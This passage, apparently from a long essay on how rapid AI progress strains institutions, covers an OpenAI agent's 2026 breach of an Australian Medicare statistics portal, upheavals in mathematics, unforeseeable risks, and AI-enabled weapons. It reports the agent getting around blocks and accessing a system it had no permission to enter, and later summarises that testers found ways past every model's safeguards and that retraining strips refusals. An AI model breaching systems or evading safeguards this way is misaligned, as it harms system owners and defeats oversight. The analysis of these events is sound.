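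In a more recent case, early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregate figures but no patients' medical histories. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent had found a way around blocks telling it "no".

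Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability after the weekend, on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

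OpenAI sent its email about 83 days after the break-in, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, about 92 days in total. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the last four weeks of its delay "validating and investigating the facts". The government's delay was much shorter, but its own systems had failed to detect the break-in.

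The law also had a gap. Australia requires firms that suffer an intrusion to disclose it within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), but it didn't require the intruder to report it. Lawmakers had little reason to add such a duty, because an intruder would normally be a criminal and wouldn't comply. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome an obligation to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first enforce existing laws against unauthorised access to computers.

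About six months before the breach, the Australian government published a national AI plan that dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that experts disagreed about the decision. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed looking for gaps in existing law first, because AI has so many uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, compared this approach to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. Both positions were reasonable at the time, which is typical of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

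According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian government changed course in November 2026, announcing a safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties and accepting 18 recommendations from a rapid review. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach. That is quick for a new regulator, but if technology were changing at ten times the usual pace, those six months would include about five years' worth of change.

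The Australian government was fairly lucky to get its warning about AI agents from a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor. Small accidents like this are one of the better ways out of the dilemma, as long as they happen before large ones and someone reports them.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

AI has already progressed fast enough to strain the mathematics profession. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in late July 2026. Many were optimistic and expected AI to keep complementing their work in the near future. Less than seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in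 parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 preprints at once, in 372 families of related results. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps oversee the main preprint server, suggested treating the release like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, which others now have to make sense of (The Indian Express, *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*). If a specialist needed, say, a month to understand each family, the release would require 31 years of expert work. Journals have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reports.

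Mathematicians' attempts to respond to AI as a community also show how long it can take to reach agreement. A group of them began the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) at a workshop in September 2025 (Harris, 2026, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*) and published it about nine months later, in June 2026. One participant, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, explained in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that they had gathered feedback widely, debated every point and waited for full consensus.

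Three months later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, produced their own declaration after about a week of discussion. They published it on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that problems are only a means to understanding, and that companies harm the field by rushing to solve them as benchmarks. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that there had been no time for a consultation like Leiden's. The medallists invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 people did so within a week, without having had a chance to change the text.

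Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections will not age well. He points out that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. This is a fair reply to the worry about unread proofs. But a backlog of decisions about new weapons would be far more dangerous than a theorem that nobody understands for 20 years, which harms no one.

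The dispute over credit is harder to postpone, because people's careers depend on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had also been using AI to study similar equations, and they published their results a few hours before OpenAI did. The Straits Times reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem because it had heard about their research, and of copying a method that had taken them months to work out. OpenAI denied having any access to their work. Whatever happened in this case, the customs for sharing credit date from a time when a rival who heard a rumour needed months to act on it, whereas one who needs only 88 hours can finish before the people with the original idea have written it up.

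Younger mathematicians have started to reconsider their careers. Three mathematics students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said they had become less likely since mid-July to continue in academic mathematics, and 9% said more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề vì AI* adds that many respondents complained that academic leaders were silent and ineffective, and that one asked for guidance instead of platitudes. The survey was an online form, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in, and respondents' intentions may change. Still, a doctorate takes about five years, and leading AI models struggled with arithmetic only three years earlier, so many of these students chose their careers before anyone could tell them what the job would be like.

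Mathematicians responded quickly in some ways. On 21 September, 13 days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, several leading figures launched the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Others founded an Association for Human Mathematics in the week of the announcement, although Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that this effort was already under way. Volunteer groups can form this quickly because they need nobody's permission, but for the same reason they can't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

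### Which delays AI could shorten

If AI can do a century of research in a decade, it could presumably speed up institutions too. An AI system at Services Australia could have read OpenAI's email within seconds and tested the vulnerability before the office opened. In negotiations, AI could compare thousands of possible packages, find those both sides prefer to no deal, and draft the text overnight. Tony Burke, Australia's minister for cybersecurity, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its systems before others do. Outside researchers had just shown how well this can work. In October they used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, and several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs.

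But analysis and drafting take only part of the time institutions need. They need the rest to get people's consent or give them a fair chance to object.

| Process | Work that AI could shorten | Time that serves consent or legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | Comparing options, drafting, finding conflicts with existing law | Public consultation, debate, votes |
| Agreeing a treaty | Finding acceptable terms, drafting, translating | Ratification by national parliaments |
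| Criminal trial | Searching the evidence and earlier cases | The defence's preparation, the jury's deliberation, appeals |
| Approving a vaccine | Analysing trial data, writing reports | Public notice, open hearings |
| Holding an election | Checking the electoral roll, counting votes | The campaign, and voters' time to judge the government's record |

The second kind of delay limits how much the first kind of help can achieve. Suppose that, in the backlog example, one of the four years spent on each decision goes on consultation, debate and votes. If AI made the other three years' work instantaneous, institutions could settle one decision a year, or ten of the 20 in the fast decade. To keep up, they would also have to fit the consultation, debate and votes into six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that the speed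 of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still hold back good decisions.

AI also helps the people who create work for institutions. A lobbyist could send a regulator ten thousand carefully argued comments on a draft rule, and the regulator would need AI just to read them. Mathematics journals already face this problem. A computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, but editors still have to judge whether it is interesting and whose ideas it uses.

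Some delays fit neither column of the table. OpenAI may have spent part of the 29 days investigating, but it was also free to take as long as it liked. Faster analysis doesn't help much when the organisation with the facts doesn't have to share them, and a legal deadline would probably help more.

Some of the time set aside for public consent could also be shortened. Democracy doesn't require exactly 15 days' notice for a meeting on vaccines, and a week might give interested people enough time to prepare, especially if AI helped them read the data. Elections are harder to speed up, because voters need to live under a policy before they can tell whether it worked. If technology advanced ten times as fast for a decade, a four-year term would cover 40 years' worth of new technology, so voters would be judging their government on decisions made for circumstances that no longer existed. Yearly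 elections would let them respond sooner, but would also give them less time to see results.

Governments can skip most of these steps by giving a president or an agency emergency powers to decide within hours. This is sometimes the right choice, as it may be in a pandemic. But people outside the government then can't point out a mistake before it takes effect, and when the world is changing quickly, the mistake might soon be too hard to undo.

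## Problems nobody has thought of yet

Rapid technical change would bring some problems that nobody has thought of yet. A parliament can't debate these problems, or use emergency powers to decide on them quickly, until someone has described them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse end their list of grand challenges with "unknown unknowns" and suggest that most of the technologies that matter may be ones nobody has imagined.

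### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

An unknown unknown is a possibility that decision-makers have not thought of, and so have given no probability. With ordinary risk, people know both the possible outcomes and the odds. An insurer can't predict which of its customers' houses will burn down this year, but it can estimate from past records how many will.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't reliably estimate the odds. One example is whether two nuclear powers will fight a war in the next 20 years. Forecasters disagree about the probability, but they all understand the question. An unknown unknown is an outcome nobody has thought of, so forecasters can't even ask how likely it is.

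People can easily confuse unknown problems with neglected ones. Few people work on who should own the asteroids, for example, but a government that began to care could hire lawyers immediately, whereas it couldn't hire anyone to work on a problem that nobody had described. A problem can also be known to some people and unknown to others. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but the generals of the time presumably hadn't thought of them.

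Some unknown unknowns are ideas rather than events. Nick Bostrom calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. Suppose a government plans to end poverty by running a billion AI workers day and night, and researchers then establish that such workers suffer. The plan now looks like a catastrophe, even though the machines haven't changed. Learning that the workers cost 20% more than expected would only have meant that the government needed a bigger budget.

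### Why there may be many

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue by analogy with the century after 1925, writing that many of its major challenges were not even close to foreseeable, even for someone who was trying hard. For example, someone in 1925 would have been unlikely to predict the damage to the ozone layer. In 1928 chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons made excellent refrigerants, which could replace gases that poisoned people when a refrigerator leaked. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these chemicals would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

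A century of discovery compressed into a decade should bring roughly as many unforeseen problems as an ordinary century, ten times as fast. There may be fewer if better simulations catch some harms early. On the other hand, Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* argues that societies depend, without noticing, on conditions that have always held, such as a medicine dissolving in the stomach. Evolution and human science have explored only a few of the ways such conditions could fail, and a superintelligence could explore many more. The essay argues against building superintelligence and doesn't consider that the same search could find weak points in time to repair them.

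New ideas are harder to predict than new devices. In 1925 people could describe an aircraft that crosses the Pacific without stopping, even if they didn't know how to build it. Six years later, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. To predict that theorem, a forecaster would have had to do much of Gödel's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse name several subjects that people know they don't fully understand, including consciousness, decision theory and the ethics of populations. A breakthrough in any of these could change how people see the other grand challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that society might ignore such a breakthrough, out of inertia or because people had learned to distrust arguments from very persuasive machines.

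Physics can be just as surprising. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out how implausible the Hiroshima bomb would seem to someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons. Two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when they come together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well, but that knowledge was of little help in judging a weapon that worked on a new principle.

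### Scoring old forecasts

One way to test this pessimism is to check how past forecasts turned out. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports on a project by Arb Research that checked predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The researchers searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and judged whether each prediction they found had come true. The figures below cover predictions about events at least 30 years ahead, and leave out 69 that were ambiguous or near misses. "Difficult" predictions went beyond the trends of their day or were oddly detailed.

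| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky asked Arb to score predictions like these, and in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* he considers the record respectable for casual guesses by people famous for something else.

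Other futurists have done much worse. Dan Luu scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, Patrick Dixon's at 10% and Michio Kaku's at 3%. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of one field did better than people who applied one big idea to everything. But Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, which probably favours those who turned out to be right.

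Even experts can fail to foresee developments in a field that is changing quickly. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

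MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that much of the last century was unforeseeable, and cite the Arb report in a footnote. But the report measures how many predictions came true, while their claim is about how many developments anyone predicted. An engineer who made ten correct predictions in 1925 and never mentioned antibiotics, computers or nuclear weapons would score 100%. A test of their claim would start from the biggest problems of the following century and search the writing of 1925 for each of them. It would count the atomic bomb as foreseen, because Wells had written about it, but not the hole in the ozone layer.

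### A crystal, a hot planet and a false hypothesis

No one can give a current example of a problem nobody has thought of. But people have sometimes relied on something for so long that they stopped thinking about it, or never worked out what would happen if it changed.

In 1996 the drug company Abbott launched ritonavir, an effective treatment for HIV. In 1998 its capsules stopped dissolving properly. The molecules had the same atoms as before but had packed into a denser crystal that was almost insoluble, so patients couldn't absorb the drug. In a 2001 paper in *Pharmaceutical Research*, John Bauer and colleagues found that the molecule bends into a different shape in the new crystal.

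Each crystal of the new form also acted as a template for more. According to Torchbearer Community, the new form took over production at a plant near Chicago, and staff probably carried specks of it to a factory in Italy. In time, neither plant could make the original form. Abbott eventually replaced the capsules with a gel version, which cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chemists had known since the 19th century that one compound can form several crystals, so they could have described this kind of failure in advance. But they didn't know that ritonavir had a second form, or that a few specks of it could stop a factory. Torchbearer Community cites an estimate that 15% to 45% of marketed small-molecule drugs have a more stable crystal form that nobody has found. These drugs won't necessarily all fail, since a form that is more stable in theory may never appear in a factory.

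Waste heat from fusion power would be a surprise that develops more slowly. Even if cheap fusion replaced fossil fuels and ended the growth of carbon dioxide in the air, nearly all the energy people use would still end up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so today's waste heat is negligible for the planet as a whole.

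The Stefan–Boltzmann law shows what would happen if it grew. The power that a warm body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and the Earth has to radiate as much heat as it receives. If fusion plants released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the outflow would have to double, so the temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin (15 °C):

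288 K × 1.19 ≈ 342 K, or about 69 °C

This assumes that the greenhouse effect keeps its present strength. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real rise would be larger.

People would notice the problem long before then. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C on the same assumption, and would require about 60 times today's energy use. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach that level in about two centuries. If it doubled every two years, as it might in an industrial explosion, it would reach that level in 12 years, and waste heat would match absorbed sunlight after about 25.

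Physicists worked out this limit decades ago, so waste heat is at most a neglected problem. But it shows how a planner could reasonably dismiss an effect as too small to matter and, if growth sped up, be wrong within a decade. It would also come from the very technology that had solved the previous climate problem. (Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.)

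The most recent case is from computer science. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether any combination of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which is that even the best algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

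On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm takes 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent and some minor factors. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough problems the algorithm takes fewer steps than 2^(cn), however small c is. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's AIs found refutations on the same day in mid-October, and that Anthropic estimates more than 800 published papers had assumed the hypothesis.

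Those papers have lost a premise, but their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow stresses. One such conclusion is that the obvious way to find k points in a network that all connect to each other is close to the best possible. Fortnow also stresses that the algorithm brings nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. Impagliazzo told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that almost nobody outside the field would feel any immediate consequences.

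Strictly speaking, this wasn't an unknown unknown either, because Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. He told AFP that he felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised. A stronger version, SETH, was disproved at the same time. Ten years earlier, Piotr Indyk had written in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that he and most of the people he had asked believed SETH, but that this was far from a universal opinion. He was defending a paper he had co-written, whose title included the words "unless SETH is false".

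That habit of stating assumptions made the damage fairly easy to trace, because anyone could see which theorems depended on the hypothesis. Policies seldom state their assumptions. For instance, a treaty that limited weapons factories by their electricity use would assume that making the weapons takes a lot of electricity. If a new process removed that need, inspectors might keep checking electricity use for years after the limit had stopped working.

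### Estimating the unseen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much they haven't seen. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next case will be of a new type. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. Suppose a historian collects 40 serious problems caused by new technologies and sorts them into types, 12 of which turn up only once. The chance that the next problem will be of a new type is then roughly 12/40, or 30%.

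If the historian removed one of the 40 cases at random, there would be a 30% chance (12 in 40) of removing a one-off, whose type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 39. The type of the next case should be about as likely to be new to someone who has seen all 40.

The estimate depends on how finely the historian sorts problems. Counting smog, acid rain and leaded petrol as separate types produces more one-offs than counting them all as air pollution. The estimate also doesn't indicate what the new problem will be or how much harm it will do.

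The estimate fails worst when the source of the cases changes. Suppose Abbott had tested 200 batches of ritonavir by the start of 1998 and found the same crystal form in every one. No form would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new form would have been zero. Then a seed crystal of a new form appeared, and soon the plant could make only that form. The historian's 40 problems come from technologies that people invented and spread over many years. If AI systems designed most new technology and automated factories spread it within months, 30% might be far too low. It could also be too high, if AI tested its inventions more thoroughly than people do, and we can't tell which from the historian's data.

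Economists have also asked how people should adjust their beliefs when they discover new possibilities. In ordinary probability theory, when evidence rules out some possibilities, the probabilities of the rest rise. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) studied the reverse, in which a new possibility is added and the probabilities of the old ones fall. Under their rule, "reverse Bayesianism", the old probabilities all fall in the same proportion.

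Suppose a fire investigator gives faulty wiring a 60% chance of having caused a fire, arson 30% and a gas leak 10%. She then learns for the first time that lithium batteries can ignite by themselves, and gives that explanation 20%. Under the rule, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, so wiring is still twice as likely as arson. But she can't use the rule to choose the 20%, and it's unsuitable if the new idea changes how the old ones compare. For example, if she learned that arsonists had started using batteries as delayed fuses, she should consider arson more likely relative to wiring than before. Crucial considerations tend to change how the old ideas compare, which makes them harder to take into account than one more possible explanation.

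In a later paper (2017), Karni and Vierø model people who anticipate their own surprise. A decision-maker can assign a probability to discovering something she can't yet describe, and a value based on whether she expects to welcome or regret it. This removes an apparent contradiction in planning for unknown unknowns, because she can assign a probability to "something that isn't on my list" without having one for any particular unknown.

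### Is the idea any use?

The claim that many problems nobody has thought of will arise within a given period is testable. Researchers could publish a list of expected problems now and check in ten years how many of the serious problems that arose were on it. If 19 out of 20 were, MacAskill and Moorhouse would have been too pessimistic. A sceptic could object that without a time limit the claim can't be refuted, because such problems could always turn up later.

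Dangers that only a superintelligence could discover are harder to test for. Nielsen points out that nobody can give a detailed example, because any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He still considers it reasonable to ask for details. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could undergo fission and why this would lead to an explosion. Nielsen's point is a good reason not to feel reassured by the lack of a detailed scenario, but it isn't evidence that the danger exists, and people could use it to defend almost any fear. The case for expecting more surprises like ozone depletion is much stronger, because such surprises have happened before.

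Problems nobody has thought of can still guide planning, because although they could upset any plan, they don't upset all plans equally. Suppose one plan is worth 100 if nothing unexpected happens and 0 if something does, because nobody can reverse it. A more flexible plan is worth 90 without a surprise and 70 with one. The flexible plan is better whenever the chance of a surprise is above one in eight. At 30%, it is worth 84 on average and the irreversible plan only 70. These numbers are invented, but a planner can choose between the two plans this way without knowing what the surprise will be. Reserves of money and spare capacity can also help without anyone knowing in advance what they will be needed for.

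Many surprises are pleasant. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because mould had contaminated one of his dishes. Bill Gasarch, who blogs with Fortnow, had just published a textbook with three chapters on the exponential time hypothesis and two other conjectures that AI refuted in the same month. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Gasarch (2026) suggests, a little ruefully, treating the refutations as good news, because many problems now have faster algorithms. So unknown dangers alone don't justify Torchbearer Community's conclusion that superintelligence should wait, because unknown benefits count against waiting.

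The better argument for caution is that people can often benefit later from a good surprise they missed at first, while a bad one may be hard to undo. Doctors made little use of penicillin for more than ten years after Fleming discovered it, and many patients died whom it might have saved, but others were still able to take it up later. Reversing the worldwide spread of an engineered virus would be much harder.

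## New weapons and the risk of war

AI could do great harm without disobeying anyone, for example by helping a user engineer a deadly virus. Making one today takes years of training and a well-equipped laboratory, and few of those who have both want to kill millions of people. A superintelligent assistant that obeyed its user could supply most of the expertise.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or runaway machines use that power. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders predicted the end of the world and then tried to bring it about. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks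 had limited success and killed dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they lack.

AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts that this will be enough. Armed forces and some open-source developers will want models without those limits, and people can remove them from models they have downloaded. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

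Safeguards on commercial models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours to find one for a later model. But it found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). Models were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

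Better alignment can make this problem worse, because people can only use an AI to carry out a plan if it follows instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) conclude in *Misalignment or misuse* that many current alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They don't think this is inevitable, and they recommend good governance above all, along with outside controls on AI systems and safeguards that are harder to break.

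Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment research has probably made the world less safe, by making AI a more attractive product and so speeding up its development. Training chatbots from human feedback, for example, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge success, which helped start the race to build superintelligence. This is the weakest part of the argument, because companies might have found another way to make chatbots pleasant, and nobody knows how much time the method saved them. Nielsen also gives the best reply to his broader pessimism. If someone in 5000 BCE had heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and the separation of powers, although they had several thousand years to do it.

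### Bostrom's urn

Nielsen builds on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

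Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't have known that bombs would be so hard to make.

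Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over ten years. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

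| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
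| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people use it in the belief that it is worth using | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Obedient AI matters most for type 1, because it increases the number of people who could use a weapon. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. If only 100,000 people have the necessary skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so there is probably no attacker. If AI gives those skills to 100 million people, the expected number is ten, even though nobody has become more violent. The rate is invented, and experts may have different motives from other people, but at any fixed rate, the expected number of attackers is proportional to the number of people with the skills.

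Weapons scientists have made the sort of mistake that Type 0 describes, on a smaller scale. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, they calculated that the bomb would release energy equal to about six million tons of TNT, and eight million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

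Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely harmful. He thinks that protecting the world against every possible type 1 vulnerability would require real-time surveillance of everyone, which would also be useful to a dictator. More limited measures could give partial protection. For example, governments could require customers to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

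### Weapons people can already describe

States could build larger nuclear arsenals without any new science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if an industrial explosion made the world's industry many times larger, states could enlarge their arsenals by a similar factor. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and crops fail, but that far larger ones might. Whether states would want so many weapons is speculative. The superpowers' stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the number of warheads has since fallen by more than four fifths while the world economy has grown several times larger, so industry alone doesn't determine the size of an arsenal.

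Engineered pathogens are a more immediate worry, because biologists can already modify viruses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a pathogen designed to spread and kill could be much worse. Each property that would make a virus so dangerous already exists in some known virus. Nielsen accepts that nobody knows whether a single virus could combine them all, but he thinks there is a considerable chance. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's MI6, said the agency was tracking the risk that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

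Mirror life is more speculative. Many of the molecules in living things occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise it, so it might spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Several of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work. This is an encouraging exception to Bostrom's remark about luck, since they chose not to draw a possible black ball. But such restraint is easiest when only a few laboratories can do the work.

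Drones are already common in war, and engineers have built winged ones the size of a bumblebee. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine swarms of deadly autonomous drones and calculate that one for each person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They calculate with a volume of 16 cubic centimetres per drone, but a drone of the size they give takes up 32. With the right figure, the drones would fill the hangar almost exactly. Using the drones would be harder than storing them, because the attacker would have to carry billions of them to their targets and give each one enough battery power to find a particular person, and nobody has shown how to do this.

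Atomically precise manufacturing is the most speculative of these technologies. It would use a machine that guides individual molecules into place and can assemble almost any stable structure. Such a machine could make medicines and computer chips cheaply, as well as every other weapon in this list. Living cells show that some version is possible, because they assemble proteins one unit at a time. But a cell works in water with a small set of building blocks, so it is weak evidence that a machine could assemble almost anything.

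### Why a shield can be threatening

How dangerous a weapon is depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. If a drone costs $500 and a missile that can shoot it down costs $50,000, a poor attacker can exhaust a rich defender. MacAskill and Moorhouse think drone swarms currently favour the attacker for this reason.

A better defence doesn't always make war less likely. By the mid-1960s, each Cold War superpower had enough warheads safe from attack, especially on submarines, to destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Bostrom notes that before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. AI that could locate submarines, or effective missile defence, could bring back the earlier situation.

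A missile shield protects a country far better if that country attacks first. Suppose the shield stops 95% of incoming warheads, and a rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first with all of them, 50 get through. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to fire back, and five get through. The rival can work this out too, and may decide to attack before the shield is finished.

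Even five warheads could kill millions of people, which would deter most leaders. But a nuclear-armed country has to worry that a rival with superintelligent advisers might believe it could find every submarine and stop every missile.

A sudden lead in AI could create the same pressure even without a particular weapon. The political scientist Graham Allison calls the danger that a leading power will start a war to stop a rival from overtaking it "Thucydides' Trap". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country falling behind might also attack while it still has a chance. For instance, if China saw that the United States would soon have an overwhelming military advantage, it might use force to prevent this.

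Countries have sometimes, but not always, attacked rivals to stop them from getting a powerful new weapon. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although some prominent people wanted it to. But Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a bomb. Governments seem more willing to strike when they think one small raid will be enough, and they might think this about a rival's data centres.

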